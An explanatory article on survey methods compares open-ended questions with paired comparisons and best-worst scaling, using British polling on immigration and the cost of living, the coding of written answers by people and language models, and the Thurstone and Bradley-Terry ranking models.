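# Open-ended questions and paired comparisons: why they give different top priorities

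## Two ways of asking people what matters most

Governments, hospitals, charities and companies often want to know what matters most to their stakeholders, the people they consult or whom their decisions affect, such as voters, patients, customers or users of an AI system. One way to find out is to ask an open-ended question, which people answer in their own words without a list to choose from. Another is the paired comparison, in which a person sees two items at a time and chooses the one that matters more, until the researcher has enough choices to rank all the items. Political pollsters have long relied on open-ended questions. Developers of AI systems rely heavily on paired comparisons, showing people two answers and asking which is better. The two methods often produce different top priorities, and whoever commissioned the survey then has to decide which result to believe.

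### Immigration or the cost of living

In late 2025, for example, Calum Weir polled British voters on the country's priorities using several question formats, and the top priority was not always the same. He published the results in *Measuring what matters* (2025), a report for the think tank Labour Together, and described the tests in *Bread, circuses, and polling errors*, an article for LabourList, a news site that covers the Labour Party.

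His open-ended question was "What are the most important issues facing the country, and why?" Immigration came first, but the reasons people gave showed that not everyone who raised it wanted less of it, which a tally would hide. One Green voter complained of "too much focus" on immigration. A Liberal Democrat wanted the country to recognise the benefits immigrants bring, but also wanted reassurance about small boats crossing the Channel.

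Weir then showed people two issues at random and asked which mattered more. The cost of living won by a wide margin, followed by the economy and health, and immigration dropped several places. His last format was best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, in which people see a small set of issues and pick the most and least important. Immigration was the only issue that many people picked as the most important and many others picked as the least. Hardly anyone picked the cost of living as the least important.

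Other pollsters' open-ended results mostly agree with his. In Ipsos' *Issues Index November 2025 (Public)* (2025), 30% of 1,008 adults named immigration as the most important issue facing Britain, 18% named the economy, 8% inflation or prices and 5% the health service. But *U.K. Leads World in Concern About Migration*, by Vigers and Reimnitz, reports a statistical tie in Gallup's 2025 survey, with the economy at 23% and immigration at 21%.

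Some of immigration's lead in the Ipsos figures comes from how the company sorts answers. It has no "cost of living" category. Its combined figure for personal finances, which includes prices, poverty and low pay, is 12%, and adding the 18% for the economy gives 30%, the same as immigration. Sorting open-ended answers can therefore split one broad worry across several categories, whereas a list gives it a single name. This can't fully explain Weir's result, though, because health also beat immigration in his paired comparisons.

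Lists have their own problems, one of which is that leaving out an option can change how often people choose the others. Weir had the polling company Opinium test this. Opinium randomly divided people into two groups and asked both to choose the most important issues from a list, but only one group's list included "cost of living". People without that option were more likely to pick immigration, while the share picking the health service barely changed. Because the groups were random, the missing option probably explains the difference. Pollsters usually let people choose up to three issues, so a new option has to take votes from others.

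Two ordinary polls show a similar shift on a larger scale. In November 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,744 adults a list of issues without "cost of living", and immigration and the economy tied at 53%. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) gave 2,121 adults a list that included it. The cost of living came top with 54%, while immigration fell to 47% and the economy to 36%. However, the effect of adding an option is hard to judge from two separate polls.

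Two separate polls cannot isolate the effect of adding one option to the list. The polls reached different people two months apart, and defence rose from 15% to 24% between them, which an extra option does not explain.

Weir's article on his study and the public summary of Labour Together's *Measuring What Matters* list the issues in order but give no percentages or sample sizes, so a reader can't tell how far immigration fell or whether the gaps between neighbouring issues exceed chance. Neither text makes clear whether the same people answered every format. Labour Together's *Polling Methodology* page describes fairly standard practice, with online panels, quotas and weighting by age, education and past vote. As of March 2026, the page's archive of data tables had no entry for this study.

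The publisher also has a stake in the answer. *Labour Together*, an entry in Smart Thinking's directory of think tanks, gives the organisation's purpose as helping Labour "govern and win again". The organisation re-formed as ThinkLabour in May 2026, as its new chief executive announced in LabourList's *ThinkLabour will be an open, collaborative organisation with no interest in factions* (2026). A finding that voters care more about prices than about immigration is convenient for a Labour government under pressure from Reform UK, whose supporters care about immigration far more than other voters do.

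The nearest check comes from Best for Britain, which campaigns for closer ties with the European Union and so has its own interest in the results. *The UK's biggest challenges*, by Brufatto and Edwicker, used best-worst scaling in a YouGov survey of 4,368 adults in September 2025. The cost of living again came first, but immigration came second, a much smaller fall than in Weir's pairs. The cost of living's first place under forced choice therefore looks fairly reliable, though immigration's exact rank looks uncertain.

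### The question formats

Survey researchers can choose from more than two formats, and small differences between them matter. The table shows the same question in each of the six most common formats.

| Format | The question | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "What is the most important issue facing the country?" | Answers in people's own words, for someone to sort into categories |
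| Closed list | "Which of these are the most important issues facing the country? Pick up to three." | The share of people who picked each issue |
| Rating | "How important is each of these issues facing the country, from 0 to 10?" | A score for every issue, with ties allowed |
| Ranking | "Put these issues facing the country in order of importance." | A full order from each person |
| Paired comparison | "Which is the more important issue facing the country: immigration or the cost of living?" | One winner per pair |
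| Best-worst scaling | "Which of these four issues facing the country is the most important, and which is the least?" | The top and bottom of each set |

The formats differ most in how far they force people to choose between issues. A rating scale forces no choice, since a respondent can give every issue a ten. A closed list with no limit on selections is much the same. When Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) let people tick as many important issues as they liked, 88% ticked the cost of living, 86% the health service, 71% the economy and 60% immigration. Most people evidently think that most of these issues are important, but that is little help to a minister deciding how to divide a budget.

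Limiting people to three issues forces some choice but doesn't show how they rank those three. Labour Together complains that when someone picks both immigration and the cost of living, the standard question doesn't show which comes first. A closed list also doesn't distinguish an issue that people reject from one they rank fourth. Best-worst scaling does, which is how Weir could see that immigration divides people. The January YouGov poll also suggests that immigration is divisive. Among people intending to vote for Reform UK, 90% had immigration in their top three, against 13% of Green voters. The range across the five main parties was much narrower for the cost of living, from 39% to 67%.

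Best-worst scaling also yields many paired comparisons from few answers. Suppose the four issues are A, B, C and D, and someone picks A as most important and D as least. A must then rank above B, C and D, and both B and C must rank above D. These two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. For a set of n items, two answers settle 2n − 3 pairs, which is a smaller share of the total as the set grows. With five items, they settle seven pairs out of ten.

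### Why each person sees only some of the pairs

A list of n issues contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each issue can be paired with n − 1 others, but multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, for example as immigration against health and as health against immigration, so the formula divides by two. The 14 issues on YouGov's November list would make 91 pairs, and the 16 on its January list would make 120.

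Judging all 120 pairs would take twenty minutes at ten seconds each, and few people would still be paying attention at the end, so researchers usually give each respondent a few pairs chosen at random. If 1,000 people judged 12 pairs each, they would make 12,000 judgments, about 100 for every pair. That is limited evidence about any single pair, but each issue appears in 15 pairs, so there would be about 1,500 judgments involving it, which a formula can combine into one score.

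Asking each person for only a few comparisons also works for more complicated choices. In an experiment for Greenpeace in May 2026, YouGov (2026) showed 2,057 adults two packages, each with four policies that Labour might propose, and asked which package they preferred, if either. The policies came from a pool of eighteen, and each person did this three times.

A paired survey produces a ranking for the group as a whole, and perhaps no single respondent would agree with it. Many of the people whose answers helped to place the cost of living above immigration may never have compared those two issues directly in the survey.

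### Salience and importance

Weir explains his results with a distinction used throughout the literature between salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind, and importance, which is how much weight a person gives it when it competes with other things. One can change without the other. Vigers and Reimnitz, who regard the open-ended question as a measure of salience, note that net migration to Britain fell from nearly 650,000 in the year to June 2024 to a provisional 204,000 in the year to June 2025, while small boats and migrant hotels dominated the news. They suggest that the coverage may have kept concern high, but also that people may have been reacting late to the earlier rise.

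Weir describes immigration as salient and the cost of living as "foundational." This is plausible, but the argument is circular. If importance means whatever wins in a forced choice, then a forced choice measures it by definition. To show that paired comparisons get closer to what people care about, a researcher needs outside evidence, such as how people vote or what they will pay for.

Priorities can also depend on whom the question says an issue is important to. Brufatto and Edwicker asked about the country and then about respondents and their communities, and immigration fell from second place to seventh. In the percentages that accompany the study, Best for Britain's *Only 1 in 4 worried about immigration in their community*, 52% put immigration among the top three issues for the country and 26% did so for themselves and their community. The format stayed the same and a few words changed,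 so anyone comparing an open-ended question with a paired one should first check that both are about the same thing.

### The same people or different people

Even when the wording matches, the results depend heavily on who answers. In a same-person comparison, every respondent answers in both formats. In a separate-group study, each format goes to a different group of people, ideally assigned at random, as in the Opinium test.

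If 30% of people name immigration when they answer freely, but the cost of living beats it in the paired comparisons, there are at least two possible explanations. All of the 30% might still choose immigration over the cost of living, while enough of the other 70% choose the cost of living for it to win. Everyone's answers would then be consistent, and the two methods would only have counted the same opinions differently. Alternatively, half of the 30% might switch to the cost of living when they see it as an option. Using each method with a separate group can show that the overall order changes, but researchers need to use both methods with the same people to find out which of these happened.

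Asking the same people both kinds of question also has a weakness, because the first answer can influence the second. Someone who has just typed "immigration" may feel bound to choose it again, or may tire of the subject, so careful researchers vary the order of the tasks. Comparing one organisation's open-ended poll with another's paired survey gives the weakest evidence, because the samples, dates and wording differ as well as the format.

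Researchers who accept that the two methods disagree interpret the disagreement in different ways. Some trust the open answer, because nobody has suggested to the respondent what the answer might be. Others trust the forced choice, because people show what they value when they have to give something up for it. A third view is that both answers are sound, but the open question measures what is on people's minds and the paired comparison measures what they would put first in a trade-off. A fourth view is that many people have no settled priorities before the survey and form them in response to the question.

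## How written answers and paired choices become rankings

Each of these views is meant to explain why two rankings disagree. A researcher produces those rankings by sorting and counting the few words respondents write or the choices they make between paired issues. This process can put different issues first even when nobody's opinion changes between the two formats, so researchers need to check it before looking for psychological explanations.

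### Coding written answers

Coding starts with a list of categories, known as a codebook. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters, asks people for the single most important issue facing the country. The study's *How was the text of the most important issue question coded* describes two versions of its list, one with fifty detailed categories and one with twelve broad ones. Researchers can carry a list over from an earlier survey, which keeps the results comparable, or build one as they read the answers.

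The list of categories has to cover a wide range of answers. Mellon (2015), in *Coding the ‘single most important issue’*, counted 28,099 different answers among the 133,917 the study had collected. Many are easy to place, such as "Immigration", which goes under immigration. Others require a judgment, such as "Jobs", which went under unemployment but could have gone under the economy. "Getting the Tories out so they stop ruining everything" went under negative comments about politics, although the writer may have cared most about what they thought the Tories were ruining.

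Coders then apply the list. The British Election Study trains its coders one to one and gives them a reference guide. Langer Research, an American polling firm, normally has two people code every answer independently, then compare their work and settle the differences (*A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*).

How often two coders agree is a useful check, but some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

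kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each put half the answers under "economy" and half under "other", they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each put 90% of the answers in the same category, chance agreement would be 82%, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44.

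A high kappa means that two coders applied the list in the same way. It doesn't show that the list is good, since they can agree perfectly on a list with no "cost of living" category.

The last step is counting, and pollsters differ in how they count someone who names several issues. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 Americans in April for the most important problem facing the country, the percentages added up to 134% because one person's answer could count in more than one category. Adding published figures together therefore risks counting the same person twice. The separate economic categories in that poll sum to about 37%, but only 32% of people mentioned any economic problem. Regrouping the categories accurately requires each person's answers.

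Counting extra mentions can also change which issues look important. Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) records the issue each person calls most important and any others they raise, for an average of 2.82 issues per person. When the other issues were included, the health service rose from 5% to 20% and immigration from 24% to 42%. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), the health service rose similarly, from 6% to 24%. Counting only the most important issue therefore leaves out most of the people who mention the health service.

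### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow and dull, and researchers increasingly give the work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?* (Mellon, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test using the British election answers and fifty categories. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, matched the original human coder 93.9% of the time, and a second human did so 94.7% of the time. Much of that agreement came from easy, repeated answers such as "immigration". When the researchers counted each distinct answer only once, the model matched 81.0% and the second human 86.6%. The British Election Study has since used OpenAI's GPT-4o to code a whole wave of answers, according to its *BES 2024 Election Provisional Dataset Codebook v2* (2024).

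Mellon and colleagues warned that their case might be the easiest, because models learn from web text that is full of discussion of the main political issues. Later studies used harder questions and had very mixed results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Hudde and Taflinger (2026), who asked 1,419 young Americans whether they would date someone from the other political party, and why, in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* The researchers devised fifteen codes and coded every answer themselves as a benchmark. Two student assistants agreed with that benchmark at kappas of 0.65 and 0.66, while Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.72 for about $1.70. The cheapest models did worse than the students, and nearly all the models improved when given 200 hand-coded examples.

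von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, were less impressed. They had three models sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories, and scored them by macro F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1. It penalises a model both for missing answers that belong in a category and for adding ones that don't, and it gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. GPT-4o did best, but scored only 0.71 with one example per category. The two human coders had a kappa of 0.91, which is a different measure but a high one. The model's mistakes also changed the totals, mainly because it put too few answers into catch-all categories such as "other". Further training on about 4,000 hand-coded answers raised its score to 0.87 and brought the totals into line, but by then someone had coded 4,000 answers by hand.

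In the summer of 2025, Langer Research had Claude Opus 4 code 1,166 answers about what was going well in Texas schools, using 45 categories. At least one code differed from the firm's own in 71% of the answers. The model coded "sports" as food and nourishment, and "access to meals" as sports. These mistakes look more like misaligned codes than misread answers. The firm had pasted the whole job into a chat window with category names but no definitions, so the test probably reveals more about that method than about the model's ability.

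Percent agreement can also make a coder look better than it is. When an answer can have several codes, most decisions are "no", so a coder who never used a category that fits 5% of answers would still be right about that category 95% of the time. In the Soria study, *High Agreement, Different Stories*, eight models agreed with a human consensus on 82% to 97% of decisions in each category but did worse on stricter measures. *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models* reports 97% accuracy for the two best models on simple questions and 88–91% on complex ones.

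Models also tend to assign too many codes. *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding* tested 21 models, and all of them did this. They found most of the codes that belonged to an answer but added many that didn't. In the Langer Research test, the model assigned an average of 1.5 codes to each answer it coded, compared with 1.2 for the human coders. In a poll that counts several mentions per person, extra codes raise the totals, probably by more for some issues than for others.

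Such errors hardly mattered in Hudde and Taflinger's study. People who wrote that they would not date across party lines also reacted coldly to dating profiles from the other party, and that result was almost identical no matter who or what coded the answers. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a much more serious problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even with the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because Baumann and colleagues found the most errors where a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, and the effect in the dating study was large.

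The same reasoning applies to a list of priorities. A few per cent of misclassified answers won't overturn a lead of 40% to 25%, but could easily reverse one of 31% to 30%. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes, since the more advanced models usually did better within each study. I would still expect a careful pollster to hand-code a random sample and compare the totals for each category with the model's, because a model with a good average score can still make serious errors in the category that comes first.

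### From paired choices to scores

Paired comparisons need no coding, because the researcher has already written the items, but the researcher still has to turn thousands of separate choices into one ranking. The simplest method is to rank items by win rate, the percentage of an item's comparisons that it wins. This is fair if every item is compared with the same opponents equally often. When a survey assigns pairs at random, an item may be paired with weaker opponents by chance, which makes its win rate too high.

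The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone offered a fuller solution in 1927, which he called the law of comparative judgment. He drew on research into how people judge physical sensations such as weight, where the same person comparing the same two objects doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone assumed that each item has an average position on a scale, but that the impression it makes varies around that average in a bell-shaped normal distribution. People choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If all items vary equally and independently, then

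P(i beats j) = Φ((m_i − m_j) / (σ√2))

Here m_i and m_j are the two averages, σ is the standard deviation of the impressions, and Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. Two items with the same average each win half the time, and the item with the higher average wins more often as the gap widens.

Researchers use the law in reverse to convert percentages into distances. If 75% of people choose A over B, the distance between them is 0.67 in units of σ√2, and if 60% do, it is 0.25. The resulting scale shows how far apart the options are as well as their order. The variation can come from one person wavering or from different people disagreeing, and researchers can't easily separate the two using a survey in which each respondent sees a few pairs once.

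In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with simpler arithmetic, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out in 1929 for chess tournaments. Each item has a positive strength, s, and

P(i beats j) = s_i/(s_i + s_j)

An item of strength 3 should therefore beat an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Only the ratios between strengths affect these probabilities, so researchers usually fix one item's strength at 1. With suitable scaling, the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves differ by less than one percentage point, and the choice between them rarely affects a ranking. AI developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from people's choices between two answers.

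To fit the model, software looks for the strengths that make the observed choices as probable as possible. At that point, the number of wins the formula predicts for each item equals the number it actually had. One way to get there is to give every item a strength of 1 and then update each strength repeatedly:

new s_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]

W_i is the number of comparisons that item i won, n_ij is the number of times it was compared with item j, and the sum runs over all its opponents. A win against a strong opponent therefore adds more to an item's strength than a win against a weak one. The model is most useful when some pairs have been compared more often than others, because otherwise the strengths rank the items in the same order as their win rates. If one item wins every comparison, no finite strength is high enough for it, so software has to add a small correction.

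A single scale of strengths also cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula requires A to beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. One person may break this rule through carelessness or by judging each pair on different grounds. Two of the eight possible ways to answer the three pairs are circular, so someone choosing at random would give circular answers a quarter of the time.

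A group's choices can be circular even when each member's choices are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three items A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A. Every item wins half its comparisons, so the fitted strengths are equal and the model predicts an even split in each pair. A reader of the scores would think people were indifferent, even though every pair has a clear winner. The scores would also depend on the survey's design. If the survey paired A with B twice as often as it showed each of the other pairs, A would score highest.

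### The same hundred people, counted two ways

An example with no circles, careless answers or changes of mind is enough to produce two different winners. One hundred people have settled views on three issues:

- 40 rank immigration first, then the cost of living, then health
- 35 rank the cost of living first, then health, then immigration
- 25 rank health first, then the cost of living, then immigration

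When asked an open-ended question, each person names their top issue, and immigration comes first with 40%. When asked about every pair of issues, each person chooses the one they rank higher. The cost of living beats health by 75 to 25 and immigration by 60 to 40, and health beats immigration by 60 to 40. Each issue appears in 200 comparisons. The cost of living wins 135, health 85 and immigration 80.

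| Issue | First-choice share | Win rate | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 35% | 67.5% | 2.01 |
| Health | 25% | 42.5% | 1 |
| Immigration | 40% | 40% | 0.93 |

Immigration ranks first by first-choice share and last by win rate, even though both are calculated from the same preferences. The first-choice share counts only the issue at the top of each person's list, while the win rate uses the whole list and gives the same order as awarding two points for a first place and one for a second. The cost of living does well on win rate because nobody ranks it last, while 60 people rank immigration last. Both counts are correct. The first-choice share measures how many people put an issue above everything else, and the win rate measures its average position across everyone's lists.

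The strengths in the table come from the updating rule. All strengths start at 1. The first round gives 1.35 for the cost of living, 0.85 for health and 0.80 for immigration, and the second gives 1.47, 0.80 and 0.75. With health rescaled to 1 after each round, the strength for the cost of living goes from 1.59 to 1.83 to 1.93 and settles at about 2.01.

These strengths give the right order but get every individual pair wrong:

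| Pair | People who choose the first issue | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living against immigration | 60% | 68% |
| Cost of living against health | 75% | 67% |
| Health against immigration | 60% | 52% |

Odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model. The cost of living beats health by 3 to 1 and health beats immigration by 1.5 to 1, so the cost of living should beat immigration by 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. It wins only 60%, so the fitted strengths are a compromise. Immigration has 40 supporters who choose it over anything and 60 people who choose anything over it, so it gets 40% against every opponent, a pattern that no single strength can describe. Immigration behaved similarly in Weir's best-worst scaling.

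The model's errors cancel out within each issue. For example, it overestimates the cost of living's wins against immigration by about eight and underestimates its wins against health by eight, so the issue's total is exactly right. A reader with the count for every pair can spot these errors quickly, but they can't be detected from the final scores alone.

### How the list of issues changes both counts

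Under either method, which issue comes first can depend on how the researcher divides up the issues. Suppose that of the 35 people who name the cost of living, 20 write about prices and 15 about wages, and the coder treats these as separate categories. Immigration still has 40%, but the cost of living is no longer a close second. Health is now second with 25%, followed by prices with 20% and wages with 15%.

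Real polls are just as sensitive to how answers are grouped. In August, immigration again led Ipsos's poll, at 24%, but the economy and prices together came to 27%. In Gallup's April poll, the government was the largest single category, at 28%, but all economic problems combined reached 32%. The gap between economic problems and the government varies a lot from month to month. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) has economic problems ahead by 38% to 25% in August but by only 31% to 30% in September.

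Pollsters can also do the opposite and combine categories, which can change which issue ranks first. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), which uses an AI tool to sort the answers of 2,000 American voters, reported in April that Iran was still the most important issue. Its total of 31% combined Iran (15%), foreign policy (11%) and war (5%). In the tables of Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which keep these categories separate, the economy leads the same poll with 25%. In February, Napolitan News Service had put the economy first with 23% and immigration second with 20%, while counting ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, separately at 8%. Adding ICE to immigration would have put immigration first. Each of these decisions can be defended, but the pollster combined related categories in April and not in February, and both times the choice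 determined which issue it reported as first.

Adding a near-duplicate of an issue to a set of paired comparisons can raise the original's win rate, whereas splitting an issue divides its first-choice share. In the example of the hundred people, a second health item could be added, such as hospital waiting times, which everyone ranks just below health. Health would then win all 100 of its comparisons with the new item, as well as 25 against the cost of living and 60 against immigration. Its win rate would rise from 42.5% to 61.7% (185 wins out of 300). The cost of living's win rate would rise only slightly, to 70%, and immigration's would stay at 40%.

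If a third health item were added and ranked just below the second, health and the cost of living would tie at 71.25%. With a fourth, health would come first, by 77% to 72%. Using Bradley-Terry strengths would not prevent this, because they give the same order as win rates when every pair is compared equally often. A researcher with the full table of pairs can at least drop the extra items and recalculate, just as a pollster with the original text can recombine prices and wages.

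### Checking whether counting explains the difference

An open-ended poll and a paired survey can disagree even when people don't think differently when they have to choose. The hundred people in the example hold the same views in both, yet the two results are as far apart as they could be. Asking the same people both kinds of question can show whether their views changed, since people whose views stay the same will choose their written answer whenever it appears in a pair.

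Some people will choose a different priority by mistake. Repeating a few pairs later in the survey would show how often people contradict themselves within a single format. Only switching between formats above that rate needs further explanation.

Polls that put the two questions to separate groups also allow a rough test, as long as the groups are comparable and the issues mean the same thing in both. If 24% of people put immigration first, at least 24% should choose it over any other issue. If the figure is lower by more than chance would produce, counting can't fully explain the different rankings. But the test is weak because it allows a wide range of results. In the August Ipsos poll, 24% named immigration and 16% the economy, so people with consistent priorities could give immigration anything from 24% to 84% of the choices between the two. The economy could therefore win by three to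 one even if nobody changed their mind.

Researchers could settle many of these arguments by publishing the original answers, the codebook and the number of wins in every pair.

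## The case for letting people answer in their own words

When the way answers are counted can't explain why an open-ended question and a paired comparison produce different top priorities, some researchers would trust the open answers. A list limits people to the issues the researcher thought of, and it can suggest answers people would not otherwise have given. An issue that someone raises unprompted was probably on their mind already, and they can say why it matters to them.

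### What a list suggests and leaves out

*Open-Ended Questions* (Züll, 2016), a guide for survey researchers, gives the example of asking people to pick the best rock band of all time from a list of famous ones. Some will pick a band only because it is on the list, and anyone whose favourite is missing has to settle for another. A paired comparison is even more restrictive because it offers only two bands at a time, and respondents have to pick one even if they like neither.

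A list of options can leave out many of the answers people would give in their own words. *Wiki surveys* (2012) describes an experiment on what people value in a job, in which nearly 60% of those who answered in their own words named something outside the researchers' five options. Almost everyone who saw the list chose one of the five, so the closed results alone did not show that anything was missing.

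*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) describes a survey that turned respondents' written answers into new items for people to rate. The highly rated issues included access to mental health care, privacy protections and the transparency of political candidates, which standard lists would probably leave out. This strongly supports using open answers to write the list, but it gives weaker support for using them to rank the issues, because the ratings came from closed questions.

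### What comes to mind first

The economists Stantcheva and Ferrario (2022) argue in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* that open answers capture "first-order" concerns, the ones people think of before anyone directs them to a particular aspect of a subject. Their evidence comes from two 2019 surveys of 5,140 Americans in total, one about the federal income tax and the other about the estate tax, which applies to wealth passed on at death. Both surveys asked people what main considerations came to mind when they thought about whether the tax should be higher or lower.

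People wrote mostly about who pays and whether that is fair. Few mentioned efficiency (effects on jobs, work and the wider economy), although an economist writing a list would probably have put it near the top. In the income tax survey, the division of the burden between rich and poor made up 50% of the topics mentioned by liberals who had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 25% of those mentioned by conservatives who had supported Donald Trump. Government spending made up less than 4% of the liberals' topics and 22% of the conservatives'. In the estate tax survey, some people raised an objection that a list of economic arguments could easily have omitted, which was that the tax falls on a family in mourning. One wrote, "You're taxing a family member for the death of their loved one?"

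Stantcheva and Ferrario accept that some of these answers are gut reactions, but consider them informative because people will keep thinking that way unless they learn more or reflect further. That is a good argument if a government wants to know how voters will react to a tax rise next week, but it is less convincing when a patient will spend a month choosing between two treatments.

Stantcheva had also analysed closed questions from the same surveys and found that distribution and fairness shaped people's views on tax more than efficiency did. This agreement with the open-ended answers is reassuring, but it means we can't use the tax surveys to tell which format to trust when the two disagree.

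Open questions can steer people too. These questions mentioned higher and lower taxes, and "lower tax" and "higher tax" were among the most common phrases in the answers about income tax. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025), a review of open questions in economics, concedes that any question draws attention to its subject. A closed question also draws attention to particular answers.

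### Reasons, and people who use the same word differently

People across the political groups in the tax surveys mentioned fairness about equally often, but they disagreed about what was fair, which a tally of mentions would not show. One person wanted everyone taxed fairly and said the wealthiest "should not escape carrying their weight". Another thought current rates were "not fairly representative" and wanted a flat tax, under which almost everyone would pay the same rate. Weir found a similar split among voters who named immigration.

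Researchers disagree about how far to believe the reasons people give. Haaland and colleagues explain that psychologists have long argued that people often make up plausible reasons after the event, while other studies suggest that people can accurately describe the main parts of their thinking. Asking people for their reasons as they decide may help, but it can also make them deliberate more than they normally would. The dispute matters less if the researcher only wants to know what someone means. The person who wrote about a flat tax may be wrong about why they favour it, but their answer still shows which kind of fairness they want.

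### John Geer's two studies

Critics have often argued that open questions measure how well people express themselves, and only partly what they think. The political scientist John Geer tested this in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988), using open questions from the Center for Political Studies, the University of Michigan centre that conducted America's main academic election surveys. Almost everyone answered, and the few who didn't seemed to lack interest in the particular question. There was little sign that they were unable to answer open questions in general.

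The two explanations predict different patterns. Someone who struggles to put opinions into words should leave most open questions blank, whereas someone who is bored by one subject should still answer questions about others. The difference matters for a ranking of priorities because little information is lost when people skip a subject they don't care about, but a lot is lost when they have strong views they can't put into words.

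In his second study, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), Geer noted that closed questions had taken over because they were cheaper and easier to analyse, though nobody had shown that open questions measured opinion badly. He ran an experiment to test whether open answers reflect the concerns important to people, and found that on balance they do.

This is good evidence that people don't just write down whatever trivial thing occurs to them, but it doesn't show that the open ranking is correct. Someone who writes "immigration" may care about it a great deal and still care more about the cost of living, so an open question could pick up important concerns from nearly everyone and still put them in the wrong order.

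### People who skip the question

More recent figures on skipping are less encouraging than Geer's. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 open questions that Pew asked its online panel of American adults between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of respondents skipped an open question, compared with 1–2% for closed questions. Only 3% of Democrats skipped a question about their choice of presidential nominee, but 52% of respondents skipped one asking for other measures that would reduce inequality between Black and White people. Some of them may have left it blank to mean "no". The effort a question required was the best predictor of how many people skipped it.

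In the election surveys of Geer's day, interviewers could encourage a hesitant person, while Pew's respondents type alone. That may explain part of the difference, though typed answers aren't necessarily worse. *Open Questions Self-Administered on the Web versus Interviewer-Administered in Person* (2024) compared the two methods in the 2016 American election study. People's comments for and against the candidates predicted their vote better when typed online than when spoken to an interviewer.

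People who skip open questions also differ from those who answer them. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* examines 30 of the organisation's open questions and finds that women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less formal education skipped more often. The median non-response rate was 13% for both Republicans and Democrats but 31% for people who leaned towards neither party, which fits Geer's explanation that non-response reflects a lack of interest. The education gap appeared even when the question asked for a single word. Writing one word takes little skill, so interest or willingness to make an effort probably explains more of that gap than fluency does.

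People who skip the question could change which issue ranks first. Suppose 1,000 people see the question and 130 skip it. Of the 870 who answer, 261 (30%) name immigration and 226 (26%) name the cost of living. If 60 of the 130 would have named the cost of living and only 20 immigration, the cost of living would have won by 286 to 281. The people who skipped would have to differ a lot from those who answered to overturn a four-point lead like this one, but a much smaller difference could overturn a one-point lead.

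Allowing several answers doesn't help with people who skip the question, but asking for shorter answers does. In Pew's 30 questions, the median skip rate was 12% for those that asked for a word or a short sentence and 17% for those that asked for several sentences. Haaland and colleagues review research which found that people give longer and fuller answers when told that a question is important and asked to take their time, but this may not persuade people to answer if they would otherwise skip. Pollsters can also give more weight to the groups that skip most, but this works only if the members of each group who answer resemble those who don't.

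### Fluent people and short answers

Fluency still matters among the people who do answer. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira, 2022) describes a survey about self-driving cars that randomly assigned Americans to different versions of a questionnaire. In the final sample, a bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 17% of the people who answered only rating scales and 24% of those who answered open questions. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the open version probably lost more of its less educated respondents. One likely cause is that the researchers threw out open answers of fewer than seven words.

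People don't need to be articulate to answer an open-ended question about the country's priorities, because "immigration" is a complete answer. Fluency matters more when a pollster asks for their reasons, and it can also matter more when they may give several answers. If every mention counts, a talkative person who lists five issues adds to five totals, while a terse person who lists one adds to only one. Counting only the issue each person calls most important removes that advantage but ignores the rest of what people said.

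Letting people speak may help those who dislike typing. Haaland and colleagues describe a study in which spoken answers were longer than typed ones, used simpler words and included more personal experience. They also warn that respondents can now have a chatbot write their answers, and that automated bots can fill in open questions convincingly. Blocking copy and paste stops only people who put the least effort into cheating. A chatbot's answer is no guide to what was on the respondent's mind.

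### Vague answers

Someone who writes "the economy" may be worried about prices, jobs or wages. A follow-up question such as "What is it about the economy that concerns you?" can usually settle which, whereas allowing several answers doesn't. The cost of asking and coding such follow-ups once made them hard to use in large surveys. In 1966 the sociologist Howard Schuman proposed putting them to a random sample of respondents. Because the sample is random, its answers show roughly what the other respondents meant. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) recommends that researchers use this method more.

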